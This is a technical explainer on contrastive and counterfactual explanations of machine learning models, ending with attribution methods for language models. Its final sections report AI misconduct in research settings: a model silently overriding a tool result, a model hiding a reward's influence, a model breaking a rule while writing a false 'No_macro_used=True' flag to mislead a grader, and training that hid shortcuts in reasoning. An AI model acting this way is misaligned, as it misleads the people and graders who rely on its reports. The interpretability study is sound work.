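For a machine learning model, "why this and not that?" can mean at least three things:

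| Question | What we compare | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why class P and not class Q for this input? | Two scores for one input | There was snow in the picture |
| Why this case and not that one? | Two real inputs | The neighbour earns more and owes less |
| What change would have altered the result? | The real input and an invented one | An extra 10,000 of income |

A foil is an alternative outcome, while a counterfactual explanation describes an alternative input. People often use the terms interchangeably, so they can easily answer a different question from the one asked.

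### Why one class and not another

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a logit for "wolf" and a logit for "dog", and its only evidence is fur and snow.

| Evidence | Adds to "wolf" | Adds to "dog" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Snow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Logit | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The plain explanation of why the model chose "wolf" identifies fur, which contributes three quarters of the logit. This would reassure most developers, since wolves have fur. The contrastive explanation of why it chose "wolf" over "dog" identifies snow, because fur contributes equally to both logits. This reveals a fault, since the model is using snow on the ground to tell wolves from dogs.

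Developers can often get this answer from tools they already have. Call an attribution method linear if its scores for the difference between two outputs equal the difference between its scores for each:

φᵢ(z_P − z_Q) = φᵢ(z_P) − φᵢ(z_Q)

Suppose z_P is the logit of the fact (the outcome that occurred), z_Q is the logit of the foil (the outcome that didn't), and φᵢ is the score of feature i. Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all satisfy φᵢ(z_P − z_Q) = φᵢ(z_P) − φᵢ(z_Q) if the baseline is the same for both classes, even when the model isn't linear. A developer can therefore explain each logit separately and subtract the scores, or explain the difference directly, and get the same result.

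Subtracting one outcome's explanation from the other's fails for methods that use only the size of a gradient. If a feature has a gradient of 2 for "wolf" and −2 for "dog", both sizes are 2, so subtracting them gives 0, but the gradient of the difference between the two scores is 4.

It also matters that the scores explain logits and not probabilities. A difference of 1 between the logits makes "wolf" about 2.7 times as probable as "dog", whatever other classes there are, but each class's probability depends on every class. Suppose the classifier has a third class, "car", whose logit is always 0. Removing the fur reduces the gap between the probabilities of "wolf" and "dog" from 0.46 to 0.36, so fur appears to favour "wolf" over "dog" even though it only makes "car" less likely.

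LIME's final fit is linear in the same sense, as long as both classes use the same altered inputs and the same selected parts. Nanavati and Prasad (2023) point out in *CLIMAX* that LIME doesn't check which classes the altered inputs fall into, so it may score the features for "dog" without a single input that the model classifies as a dog. Their method samples more widely until every class is present, then fits a logistic regression to the boundary between classes. With more than two classes, it compares one class with all the others together, so it explains why the picture is classified as a wolf rather than anything else, but not specifically why it isn't classified as a dog.

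### Foil trees

A difference in scores shows which features mattered but not which values would have led to the other class. Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, get values from a small decision tree:

1. Take the model's output as the fact and choose a foil.
2. Collect or generate inputs, and label each with the model's output.
3. Train a decision tree to separate the foil from all other classes, giving more weight to inputs similar to the one in question.
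4. Find the leaf (the end of a branch) that contains the input, and the nearest leaf that predicts the foil.
5. Drop the tests that lead to both leaves, and merge any remaining tests of the same feature.
6. Report the tests that remain on the way to the foil.

For the wolf photograph, suppose the classifier settles ties in favour of "dog". A tree might test for fur first and then for snow. The photograph ends at the leaf "fur, snow", and the nearest leaf for "dog" is "fur, no snow". The two leaves differ only in snow, so the explanation is that the photograph would have to contain no snow to be classified as "dog".

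Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method on three small datasets with four kinds of model. The explanations contained 1.33 tests on average, although the datasets had between 4 and 13 features. The trees agreed well with the models, averaging an F1 score of 0.93. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. For three of the four models trained on diabetes records, the method sometimes found no difference between fact and foil and so gave no explanation.

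The researchers did not test the explanations on users, and their one printed example shows why such testing matters. The system's explanation for why an iris is a setosa and not a versicolor is that a versicolor would need a petal width of at most 0.8 cm and a sepal width above 3.3 cm. But in this well-known dataset, setosas have petals at most 0.6 cm wide and versicolors have petals at least 1 cm wide, so the explanation seems to have the two species the wrong way round. Even when a tree agrees closely with a model, the explanation can be wrong if a later step mixes up the branches.

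The method also needs a foil, the alternative outcome to compare with the actual one. Van der Waa and colleagues used the model's second most likely class in every test, but they acknowledge that a user may have a different contrast in mind. For example, if a self-driving car's second most likely action was to steer left, the default explanation would cover why it didn't steer left, even if the developers wanted to know why it didn't brake.

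Lipton showed that treating "why P?" as "why P and not anything else?" means giving all the causes of P, which loses the advantage of having a foil. Miller suggests asking users for the foil where possible, and otherwise inferring it from what would have been normal in the situation, or even from gestures and eye movements. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest learning from users' feedback. For a developer, the simplest solution is a tool with a field for the expected output.

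### Why one applicant and not another

The loan model has only two outcomes, so comparing classes adds nothing. Applicant A may be more interested in why neighbour B got a loan. Du and colleagues recommend computing attributions for both people and comparing the two lists. With the average applicant as the baseline, the scores are:

| | Applicant A | Neighbour B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
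| Debt ratio | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| Late payments | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

The late payment is the main reason in A's ordinary explanation, but it contributes nothing to the gap, just as when B is the baseline. Income and the debt ratio each account for half of the gap.

This recipe works for a model that adds up separate effects, because the baseline cancels out, but it can fail for other models. Suppose a different lender uses the both-needed rule and approves only applicants who have a job and a guarantor. Applicant E has both and applicant F has only a job. With a baseline of neither, Shapley values give E's job and guarantor 0.5 each and F's features 0 each. Subtracting the lists gives the job half the credit for the difference between E and F, which breaks Lipton's condition because both applicants have one. Using F as the baseline when explaining E's result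 fixes this, since the job then scores 0 and the guarantor scores 1.

The answer also depends on who the person is compared with. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) describes contrastive methods as comparing a case with a reference group close to it. Lenders in the United States have long had to make a similar choice, because the law requires them to give specific reasons, usually no more than four, when they refuse credit. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes official guidance suggesting that lenders look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed.

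Under the first approach, the hypothetical lender would tell A about the late payment. Under the second, if the people who barely passed resemble B, it would mention income and debt. Either notice would be correct. The lender doesn't have to disclose which comparison it made, or even whether a factor was too high or too low. Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether lenders use these two methods.

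### Searching for a change that alters the result

A would just qualify for a loan with 10,000 more in income, a debt ratio 10 points lower, or one fewer late payment, because any one of these changes would raise A's score from −0.5 to 0. A can't learn this from either comparison.

Anyone can find these changes by hand in a weighted sum, but a neural network requires a search. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed one for producing counterfactual explanations, which people affected by automated decisions could use without having to understand the model. The search minimises

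λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real input, x′ is the altered one, f is the model and y′ is the desired output. The first term measures how far the model's output for x′ is from y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from x. The search starts with a small λ and raises it until the output is close enough to y′.

Features have different units, so the distance d divides each change by how much the feature typically varies:

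d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of people's values for feature k from the median value. Suppose it is 10,000 for income and 5 points for the debt ratio, and ignore late payments. A raise of 10,000 then has a distance of 1, while a 10-point cut in the debt ratio has a distance of 2, so the search changes income and leaves the debt ratio unchanged. With λ at 4, the best raise is only 5,000, because a larger one would add more to the distance than it takes off the error. The best raise is 9,000 with λ at 20 and 9,900 with λ at 200. Because the distance adds up absolute changes, the search tends to alter only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

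If more than half of all applicants have no late payments, the median absolute deviation for late payments is zero, and the formula divides by it. Someone has to choose a substitute value, and that choice affects whether the recommended changes include late payments.

Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters, using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they searched for changes that would lead to an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search gave some students fractional or negative values for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. When the researchers allowed only those two values, the search returned a grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. After they switched to the distance above, the changes became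 believable, and three students needed only a different exam score, such as 34 instead of 39.

For the two Black students, the search changed their exam scores and their race, which it changed to white. This proves that the network's predictions for them depended on race. If the search had left race unchanged, that would not have proved that the predictions ignored it, because a counterfactual mentions only some of the features that matter. So a regulator can't conclude that a lender ignores race, even after reading a thousand explanations that never mention it.

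On images, the search can change the class through many invisibly small changes to pixels, a problem it shares with activation maximisation. Researchers call these altered images *adversarial examples* and use them to attack classifiers. Wachter and colleagues conclude that an altered input must be realistic as well as close to the original, and that the method needs further research before people can rely on it for images.

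### Enough to change the result, but not necessary

People may conclude too much from a counterfactual. An income of 50,000 would have been enough for A to be approved, but it wasn't necessary, since A would also have been approved with an income of 45,000 and a debt ratio of 35%.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) shows that this gap is unavoidable. It lists nine properties that people might want from a counterfactual method and proves that some combinations are impossible. For example, no method can always return a part of the actual input where any change would alter the decision.

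One example is a program that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It picks the beach on hot days, the mountains on mild days if the friend likes climbing or on freezing days if the friend likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. It would still pick the cinema if the friend liked climbing, if the day were mild, or if the day were mild and the friend liked skiing. So no part of this input had to be as it was for the program to pick the cinema. A method can either give no answer or make a weaker claim, such as that hot weather would have led to the beach.

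Amgoud and Cooper identify five types of counterfactual explanation, some about a whole class and others about a single case. Nearly all existing methods produce only one type, which gives new values that would change the decision in a single case. For example, an income of 50,000 would have been enough for applicant A, but the lender refused applicant C, who earns 60,000.

### Pertinent negatives

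Sometimes an outcome occurs because something was missing. A doctor may diagnose flu rather than pneumonia in a patient with a cough and a fever because the patient has no chills and isn't coughing up phlegm. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, borrow the medical terms for this. A *pertinent positive* is the smallest part of the input that would be enough for the same classification, and a *pertinent negative* is the smallest addition that would change it.

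In the wolf photograph, snow is the pertinent positive, since snow alone gives "wolf" a score of 1 and "dog" a score of 0. Suppose adding a collar would raise the "dog" score by 2, to 5. That is higher than the 4 for "wolf", so the missing collar is a pertinent negative. A typical attribution method wouldn't find it, because the collar is absent from both the photograph and the baseline and therefore gets an attribution score of 0.

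To find a pertinent negative, Dhurandhar and colleagues search for an addition δ that minimises

c × max(s_P − s_Q, −κ) + β Σ|δᵢ| + Σδᵢ² + γ × unrealism

After the addition, s_P is the score of the original class and s_Q is the highest score of any other class. The first term falls until the other class leads by κ. The next two keep the addition small and limited to a few features. The last penalizes altered images that an autoencoder trained on real examples can't reproduce well, because they are probably unrealistic. The constants c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms.

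For a handwritten 3, the method found that adding a short horizontal stroke at the top would have turned it into a 5. The search goes to whichever class is easiest to reach, so the user doesn't choose the 5. A developer who wants a particular foil could replace s_Q with that class's score.

This version needs the network's gradients and treats zero as the absence of a feature. That suits white digits on a black background but not a loan application, where a debt ratio of zero is remarkable information. Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, adapted the method to tables and to models that can only be run from outside. Their version makes three changes:

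- **Base values.** Each feature has a value that stands for "nothing unusual". The user can set it, and otherwise it is the median of a number or the most common category. A pertinent negative may only move values at least as far from the base as they already are.
- **Estimated gradients.** The search nudges the input in random directions and records how the output changes. The researchers used 50 random samples in each of 100 steps, so one search takes about 5,000 runs of the model.
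- **Categories as numbers.** The most common category becomes 0, and rarer ones get numbers closer to 1. If three categories occur 11, 6 and 1 times, they become 0, 0.5 and 1.

The rule about base values can exclude the most useful answer. If the base is the average applicant, with an income of 45,000, the method could raise A's income from 40,000 to 50,000, because both are 5,000 from the base. But it could never remove the late payment, because having none is the base value. If the base income were 47,000, the method would have to raise A's income to at least 54,000, although 50,000 is enough.

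Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, using decision trees and random forests. Every pertinent negative it returned changed the class. LIME doesn't produce pertinent negatives, so the researchers constructed them from its scores by resetting the features that supported the prediction to their base values. Between 9% and 49% of these changed the class, which shows mainly that LIME's scores are a poor guide to what would change a decision. The researchers also asked a finance expert to judge explanations of the decision tree without knowing which method had produced them. The expert found 39 of the method's pertinent negatives convincing and 15 of LIME's, out of what appear to be 50 each. A neuroscientist who judged explanations about smells gave similar ratings. Two experts are a small sample, and they rated whether the explanations made sense, which measures plausibility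 rather than faithfulness.

### Too many answers

The most common objection to counterfactuals is that there are too many of them. Besides the three changes listed above, A could earn 5,000 more and cut the debt ratio by 5 points, or combine changes in countless other ways. A distance measure picks one based on the spread of values among all applicants, which doesn't show what is easy for A.

Wachter and colleagues reply that the lender should offer several different counterfactuals, which their search produces if it starts from several random points. Du and colleagues also recommend finding multiple contrast cases.

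Barocas and colleagues answer that this conflicts with one of the method's main attractions for companies, that it keeps the model secret. In the loan example, each of the three changes takes A exactly to the boundary between refusal and approval. The boundary of a weighted sum of three features is a plane, and three points determine a plane. If A knows that the model is a weighted sum, three explanations therefore reveal enough to predict its decision for anyone. Predicting a complicated model's decisions would take many more explanations.

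If the lender offers only one counterfactual, it decides what A learns, and Barocas and colleagues warn that it may choose in its own interest. It could recommend paying off debt because it sells a product for that. This objection matters little for developers, who can search their own model for counterfactuals as often as they like.

### Changes that nobody can make

A past late payment can't be undone, and the law students could not change their race. The usual fix is to hold such features fixed during the search. This removes impossible advice but not all bad advice, because people can change the other features only by changing their circumstances.

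Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that uses income and length of employment. An applicant who follows the advice to earn more might take a better-paid job. That resets the length of employment, so the lender may refuse again. An applicant who waits for a raise gains on both features and needs less extra income than advised. The search for a counterfactual misses both effects because it changes one feature and holds the others constant. To predict them, the lender would need a causal model of the applicant's life, which would require collecting more personal information.

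Wachter and colleagues accept that their method treats features as independent. They argue that accurate causal models are very hard to build and that explanations have uses besides advice, such as helping people find errors in their data. If the lender recorded A's late payment by mistake, the counterfactual about late payments is the most useful of the three, because it shows A that correcting the record would be enough to get the loan. A counterfactual that describes an impossible change can be just as useful to a developer. "The prediction would be average if this student were white" gives the student no usable advice, but it shows the developer that the model's prediction depends on race.

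### Advice that goes out of date

A counterfactual describes the model that made the decision, but applicants act on it months later. Barocas and colleagues list a stable model among the hidden assumptions of such explanations. Suppose A reaches an income of 50,000, but retraining has meanwhile lowered the weight on income from 0.05 to 0.045. A's score is now 2.25 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.25, and the lender refuses again. The smallest changes are especially likely to become insufficient after retraining because they take the applicant only just across the boundary.

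The lender could recommend a larger change to leave a margin, or promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. With a margin, A would have to change more than the current model requires, and with a promise, the lender would have to approve some people whom it would refuse under the new model.

Barocas and colleagues also point out that the advice assumes a monotonic model. If the model is not monotonic, an income of 50,000 might be enough while 55,000 is not, and an applicant who earned more than advised could be denied the loan. Constraining the model to be monotonic during training prevents this. Retraining is less of a problem for developers investigating a past failure, provided they have kept a copy of the old model.

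### Changing the prediction without changing the outcome

A could reduce the recorded debt ratio by moving a loan into a relative's name. This would change the model's output but not A's ability to repay. Barocas and colleagues treat such gaming as one more result of the mismatch between features and actions. They argue that the only way to prevent it is to build the model from features that cause the outcome.

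The same mismatch can mislead people acting in good faith. In the pneumonia model, a patient's predicted risk of death would be lower if the patient had asthma. It would be dangerously wrong to conclude that asthma lowers the patient's actual risk. Wachter and colleagues state that a counterfactual describes only what the model depends on, which need not match reality. A doctor choosing a treatment would need evidence about causes from outside the model, but a developer who sees the asthma result has found a fault in the model.

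## Why a language model produced one output rather than another

The loan model can only approve or refuse, so an applicant who asks "why?" has only one possible foil. A language model chooses each token from many thousands, so a useful explanation depends on which other token the person asking expected. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied foils to single tokens. Their example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the early language model GPT-2 continued with "barking". A developer might ask why it didn't choose "crying", or why it didn't choose "walking".

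### Scoring the difference between two tokens

Some invented contributions show how the two answers can differ:

| Word in the prompt | Adds to "barking" | Adds to "crying" | Adds to "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| dog | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| from | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Logit | 8 | 6.5 | 7 |

The plain explanation of "barking" gives "from" the highest score, because a word ending in "-ing" usually follows it. But "from" adds just as much to "crying" and "walking". "Dog" accounts for the whole lead of "barking" over "crying", and "stop" for its whole lead over "walking". Yin and Neubig report a similar weakness in plain methods such as multiplying the gradient by the input, which usually give the highest score to the token just before the prediction.

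A language model computes each token's logit by multiplying its final activations, h, by a list of weights for that token. The difference between the logits of P, the token it chose, and Q, the alternative, is therefore

z_P − z_Q = h · (w_P − w_Q)

where w_P and w_Q are the two lists of weights. An attribution method can start from this single number and work back to the prompt.

Early tests used sentences in which researchers already knew the decisive word. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) includes sentences with a pronoun that has to agree with an earlier noun. It ranks the words by their contribution to the logit difference and scores each explanation as 1 divided by the rank of the first decisive word, so the score is 0.5 if that word ranks second. The models had between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Real failures are harder to study because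 nobody knows the decisive word in advance, and it may be unclear which output token to explain.

### Collecting real failures

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried the method on ordinary benchmark failures. They collected 926 wrong answers from two small open models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The larger one, with 4 billion parameters, did the agent tasks, and the other, with 0.6 billion, did the rest. They prepared each failure in four steps:

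1. Four large language models each identify the earliest token at which the answer went wrong. People check the cases in which at least two of them agree.
2. The researchers look through the ten tokens that the failing model ranked highest at that point. They take the highest-ranked one that would have put the answer back on a correct course.
3. If none of the ten would, they look through the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and then try to think of a suitable token themselves.
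4. They discard the pair unless the wrong token's logit is more than 1 higher, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable as the alternative.

The first step was fairly reliable. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two of the four models placed the error within three tokens of each other in 87 to 89% of cases, and people approved 86 to 97% of those. Most failures dropped out anyway:

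| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Average input (tokens) | Failures with a clean pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Agent tasks with tools | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

The percentages imply about 196 clean pairs, or 21% of all the failures. It is less certain how many of these the researchers analysed, because an appendix refers to "all 21" clean IFEval cases, while the percentage implies 55.

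The researchers therefore had no pair of tokens to explain in nearly four out of five failures. The main obstacle was the second step, finding an alternative token that would have led to a correct answer. They found none in about two thirds of the IFEval and GAIA2 failures. Some IFEval and GAIA2 answers never ended. In programming, they could not identify the first wrong token in 43% of cases and found no alternative in another 37%.

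Requiring a full recovery excludes some failures that a looser rule would keep, because a very small model may fail whichever token it writes next. To see whether a looser rule would change the explanations, Tan and colleagues took 12 failures and tried three other alternatives for each. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. This suggests that the exact choice of alternative matters little when a clean one exists, but it doesn't show that the method would work on failures without one.

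### What the heat maps showed

Tan and colleagues explained each clean pair with AttnLRP, the version of relevance propagation for transformers. In one IFEval task, a user asked for a travel itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare and forbade commas. The smaller model began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, when "and" would have been acceptable. A token has a positive score if it favoured the comma and a negative score if it favoured "and".

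The word "commas" in the instruction should therefore have a negative score. Its score was clearly negative in the model with 4 billion parameters but not in the model with 0.6 billion. An appendix nevertheless presents the same sentence as a success for AttnLRP, because AttnLRP gives "not allowed" and "commas" more importance than plain gradients do. Both descriptions could be right if the words affected the small model in the wrong direction, so that mentioning commas made a comma more likely.

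Tan and colleagues call this pattern underweighting a relevant token. It was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Of 20 IFEval failures, 14 showed only underweighting, one showed only overweighting of an irrelevant token, and five showed both.

Overweighting was more common in programming and agent tasks. In one programming task, the model had to write a function that returned the even digits between a and b, even if b was smaller. Correct code would have started the range with "(min", but the model wrote "(a". The heat map gave a high score to the "(a" in the function's first line, and the model had apparently copied those characters.

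The main finding, that the instruction had too little influence, comes close to restating that the model broke it. The heat map does help rule out the possibility that the instruction had a strong influence but something else outweighed it. But it doesn't show why the influence was weak, which the developers would need to know before changing the training data.

Tan and colleagues report that mathematics errors were harder to explain than errors on the other three benchmarks, where the heat map alone was enough in most of the clean cases. Many mathematics errors remained unexplained even after closer analysis. In an early round of labelling, two researchers assigned patterns only to the failures they considered explained, which were 18 of 21 cases on IFEval, 12 of 19 in programming and 5 of 16 in mathematics.

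In one unexplained case, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 and, after writing 1.4, chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The correct value is about 1.415. A heat map can show that the model used the numbers in the problem, but not where its calculation went wrong. Tan and colleagues think explaining such errors may require tracing individual neurons.

Interpreting the maps also takes judgment. At first, the two researchers agreed in only 47 to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, on whether a failure had been explained, and in 39 to 58% on its pattern. After they discussed their definitions, agreement on programming failures rose to 88% for whether a failure had been explained and 83% for its pattern. They give no later figures for the other benchmarks.

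A masking test gives better evidence that the highlighted tokens mattered. For 60 failures, the researchers hid the highest-ranked tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. On average, they had to hide 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with a similar method and 3.7 with plain gradients. The model's new first choice could still be wrong. The researchers also didn't compare these results with hiding tokens picked at random.

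Tan and colleagues also gave the IFEval failures to larger Qwen3 models, which corrected most of them. In the corrected cases, the instruction, the task description and the words already written all had negative total scores, which the researchers take as evidence that the larger models' improvement is real. But the scores add up to roughly the logit difference, so when a larger model reverses that difference, some scores have to become more negative, whatever the reason for the improvement.

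In another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, the scores shifted most early in instruction training, between steps 1,000 and 2,000. This shift was mainly in the scores for the task description and the model's own preceding words, while the scores for the instruction changed more gradually.

### Five choices behind an attribution score

The model's own words complicate all of these heat maps because they serve as both output and input. "In the land of thy golden halls" was output when the model wrote it, but became input for the next token. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attribution scores for such models have no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things, whose initials spell SCOPE. Nguyen works at Guide Labs, the company that developed Steerling-8B.

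| Choice | What it specifies | The choice in the comma example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number to explain | The comma's logit minus the logit of "and" |
| Conditioning | What to hold fixed | Nothing |
| Output | The part of the text to explain | One comma |
| Process | How the model generates text | One token at a time, from left to right |
| Eligible features | What can receive a score | The prompt and the words already written |

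Nguyen illustrates the choices with a translation. The user asks for "The dog is black" in French, and the model writes "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score, integrated gradients attribute "noir" mainly to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt tokens can be scored, the explanation is "black". Both explanations are correct, but a user who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from needs the second.

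Nguyen uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for mistaking the first kind of map for the second. Suppose a model writes a summary that contains an invented fact, and a map gives most of the weight to the summary's words before that fact. A passage in the source document may have led the model to write those words, but a developer might conclude that the document played no part and change how the model generates text. To find such a passage, the developer should hold the summary so far fixed and score only the document.

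The words a model has already written can receive a large share of the attribution. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to the model OLMoE as it answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each. On average, the words it had already written received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, and the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, 10%. The other 36% went to formatting tokens, especially the one that marks the start of the text, which tends to receive attribution even though it has no content. The shares could differ with longer answers or other methods.

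When Nguyen held the earlier words fixed, the ranking of the prompt's tokens also changed. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63, and on average only 56% of the top five tokens stayed the same.

Even the choice between a token's logit and the logarithm of its probability made a difference, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between the two rankings. A contrastive question avoids this particular choice. To turn a logit into a log-probability, a model subtracts a term that is the same for every token, so

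log p_P − log p_Q = (z_P − c) − (z_Q − c) = z_P − z_Q

where c is the shared term. Naming the alternative therefore settles one of the ambiguities, but the developer still has to decide whether the model's earlier words can receive a score.

The choice of what to hold fixed also affects whether the scores add up to the change in output they should explain. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, so a router sends each token to a few of many modules. Integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the real input in steps, and the router may switch modules along the way. A switch makes the output jump, and the gradients don't capture that jump. With 50 steps, the typical gap between the total of the scores and the change in output was 121% of that change. With 200 steps, it was 47%, but only 17% if the router kept the modules it had chosen for the real input.

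Scores with a large gap could still be useful. When Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their scores, the output fell faster than with random orders for 91% of the tokens explained, and the size of the gap was only weakly related to success on this test. Nguyen also notes that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover scores that fail to add up. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out using these scores to predict the effect of a change, though this isn't evidence that they can predict it.

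### Attribution graphs

A heat map shows which tokens mattered but not what the network did with them. An *attribution graph* adds the steps in between. It is a diagram in which each point is part of the network's internal state and each line estimates how much one point contributed to another. In the version that Anthropic uses, the points are features from sparse autoencoders or similar networks, and researchers build the graph as follows:

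1. Run the model and record which features are active.
2. Choose an output to explain.
3. Multiply each feature's activity by the gradient of a later feature, or of the output, with respect to it. The result estimates the earlier feature's effect.
4. Remove the weak connections and any point with no path to the output.
5. Use the features' labels to interpret what remains.

If a feature has an activity of 2 and the gradient of the logit difference with respect to it is 1.5, the feature contributes about 3 to the logit difference. A second feature with an activity of 2 and a gradient of −1 contributes about −2, so together they favour the chosen token by about 1.

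Such graphs require a trained set of features for every model and much expert time, and researchers mostly use them on short prompts. Tan and colleagues built a simpler kind of graph for long inputs. Each point is the whole activation for one token at one layer, and each line is the relevance that AttnLRP passes between two points. Between each pair of layers, they keep the strongest lines until these make up at least 85% of the total strength. With strengths of 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, for example, they would keep the first three. Computing 16 points at a time cut the time for a 252-token input from 1.26 seconds to 0.09.

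In one graph, the prompt told the model to repeat a request and then suggest two product names, each inside double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model should have opened a bracket, but it wrote "First", the first word of the next part of the prompt. The logit of "First" was 5.25 higher than the bracket's, which made it about 190 times as probable. The heat map didn't help because it had high scores on both sides.

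The graph showed the balance between the bracket and "First" shifting across layers. At layer 16, the relevance of the bracket jumped from 6.7 to 14.0 and overtook that of "First". But "First" then made large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23, while the bracket did so only at 22 and 24. This locates the layers where "First" gained its lead, but doesn't explain what they were doing, because whole activations, unlike features, have no labels.

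### Why Claude reported 491 instead of 492

Labelled features helped Anthropic's researchers answer a contrastive question about Claude Opus 4.6. In pre-release tests, the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was wrong or surprising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a conversation in which a user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The instructions said that the user couldn't see the tool's output and that Claude should report results accurately. Claude replied 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

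This would have counted as a success on an arithmetic test, but it is a fault for someone who relies on Claude to report what a program returned. Several explanations seemed possible. Claude might have rechecked the sum after seeing the tool's result, kept an answer it already had, or planned to mislead the user.

The researchers first used a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. Its descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to that answer instead of using the tool's. The descriptions also mentioned deception and an incorrect result, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

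Because such descriptions often contain false details, the researchers built an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active while Claude was still reading the problem, before it called the tool. When Claude wrote its final answer, it drew on both this earlier result and a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's output, but it drew more strongly on the earlier result, which is why it said 491 and not 492.

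But the graph supports only part of the explanation. It confirms that Claude had an answer before it called the tool, but a feature for "ends with 91" doesn't show whether Claude intended to deceive. The graph also doesn't explain why Claude didn't mention the discrepancy, which is arguably the more serious fault. And the strengths in a graph are estimates from gradients, whereas Barez and colleagues require an intervention before they accept a causal claim. One such intervention could be to suppress the "ends with 91" features and see whether Claude then reports 492.

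### Whether models explain themselves faithfully

A user who wanted to know why Claude said 491 would probably ask it. A language model can explain an answer afterwards, or it can write out reasoning before answering, often called its *chain of thought*, but either account may not match the process that produced the answer.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, tested explanations written afterwards. They used two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and four sets of multiple-choice questions:

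1. The model answers a question, and an attribution method scores each word of the prompt by its contribution to the answer.
2. The model explains the answer five times, and the same method scores each word by its contribution to each explanation.
3. The researchers calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

Across more than 85,000 answers, the average correlations were low, ranging from 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and from 0.39 to 0.46 with integrated gradients. Correlations also varied a lot between explanations of the same answer. For one set of questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's worst explanations averaged 0.05 with LIME and its best averaged 0.32. In one example, a model answered "windy" to a question about sails. Its best explanation was that wind fills the sails, while its worst was mostly about calm seas. Right and wrong answers had almost the same scores,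 so a consistent explanation doesn't indicate that the answer is correct.

A low correlation doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because writing a paragraph about sailing may depend on words in the prompt that don't matter for choosing an option. The result also depends heavily on the attribution method, and those methods can be wrong about the model. When the researchers trained models to produce explanations with higher correlations, the improvement carried over to other sets of questions but not to the other attribution method. The models may have learned to score higher on one measure without describing their reasons any better.

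A more direct test is to change one part of the prompt and check whether the model's response mentions it. In an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. Without a reward for even numbers, the model always gave an odd one. With the reward, it almost always gave an even one, and its responses never mentioned why. The reward caused the difference, so any account that omits it leaves out the contrastive explanation. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the tester has to guess which part of the prompt matters.

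When researchers don't suspect a particular clue, they have to look inside the model. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are small automated scripts, in a task. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. A natural language autoencoder's descriptions of its internal activity referred to a grader that this line might mislead, but the model's written output did not. The false line is visible in the program, but the claim that it was meant to mislead a grader rests on these descriptions, which can be wrong.

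Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly) also reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

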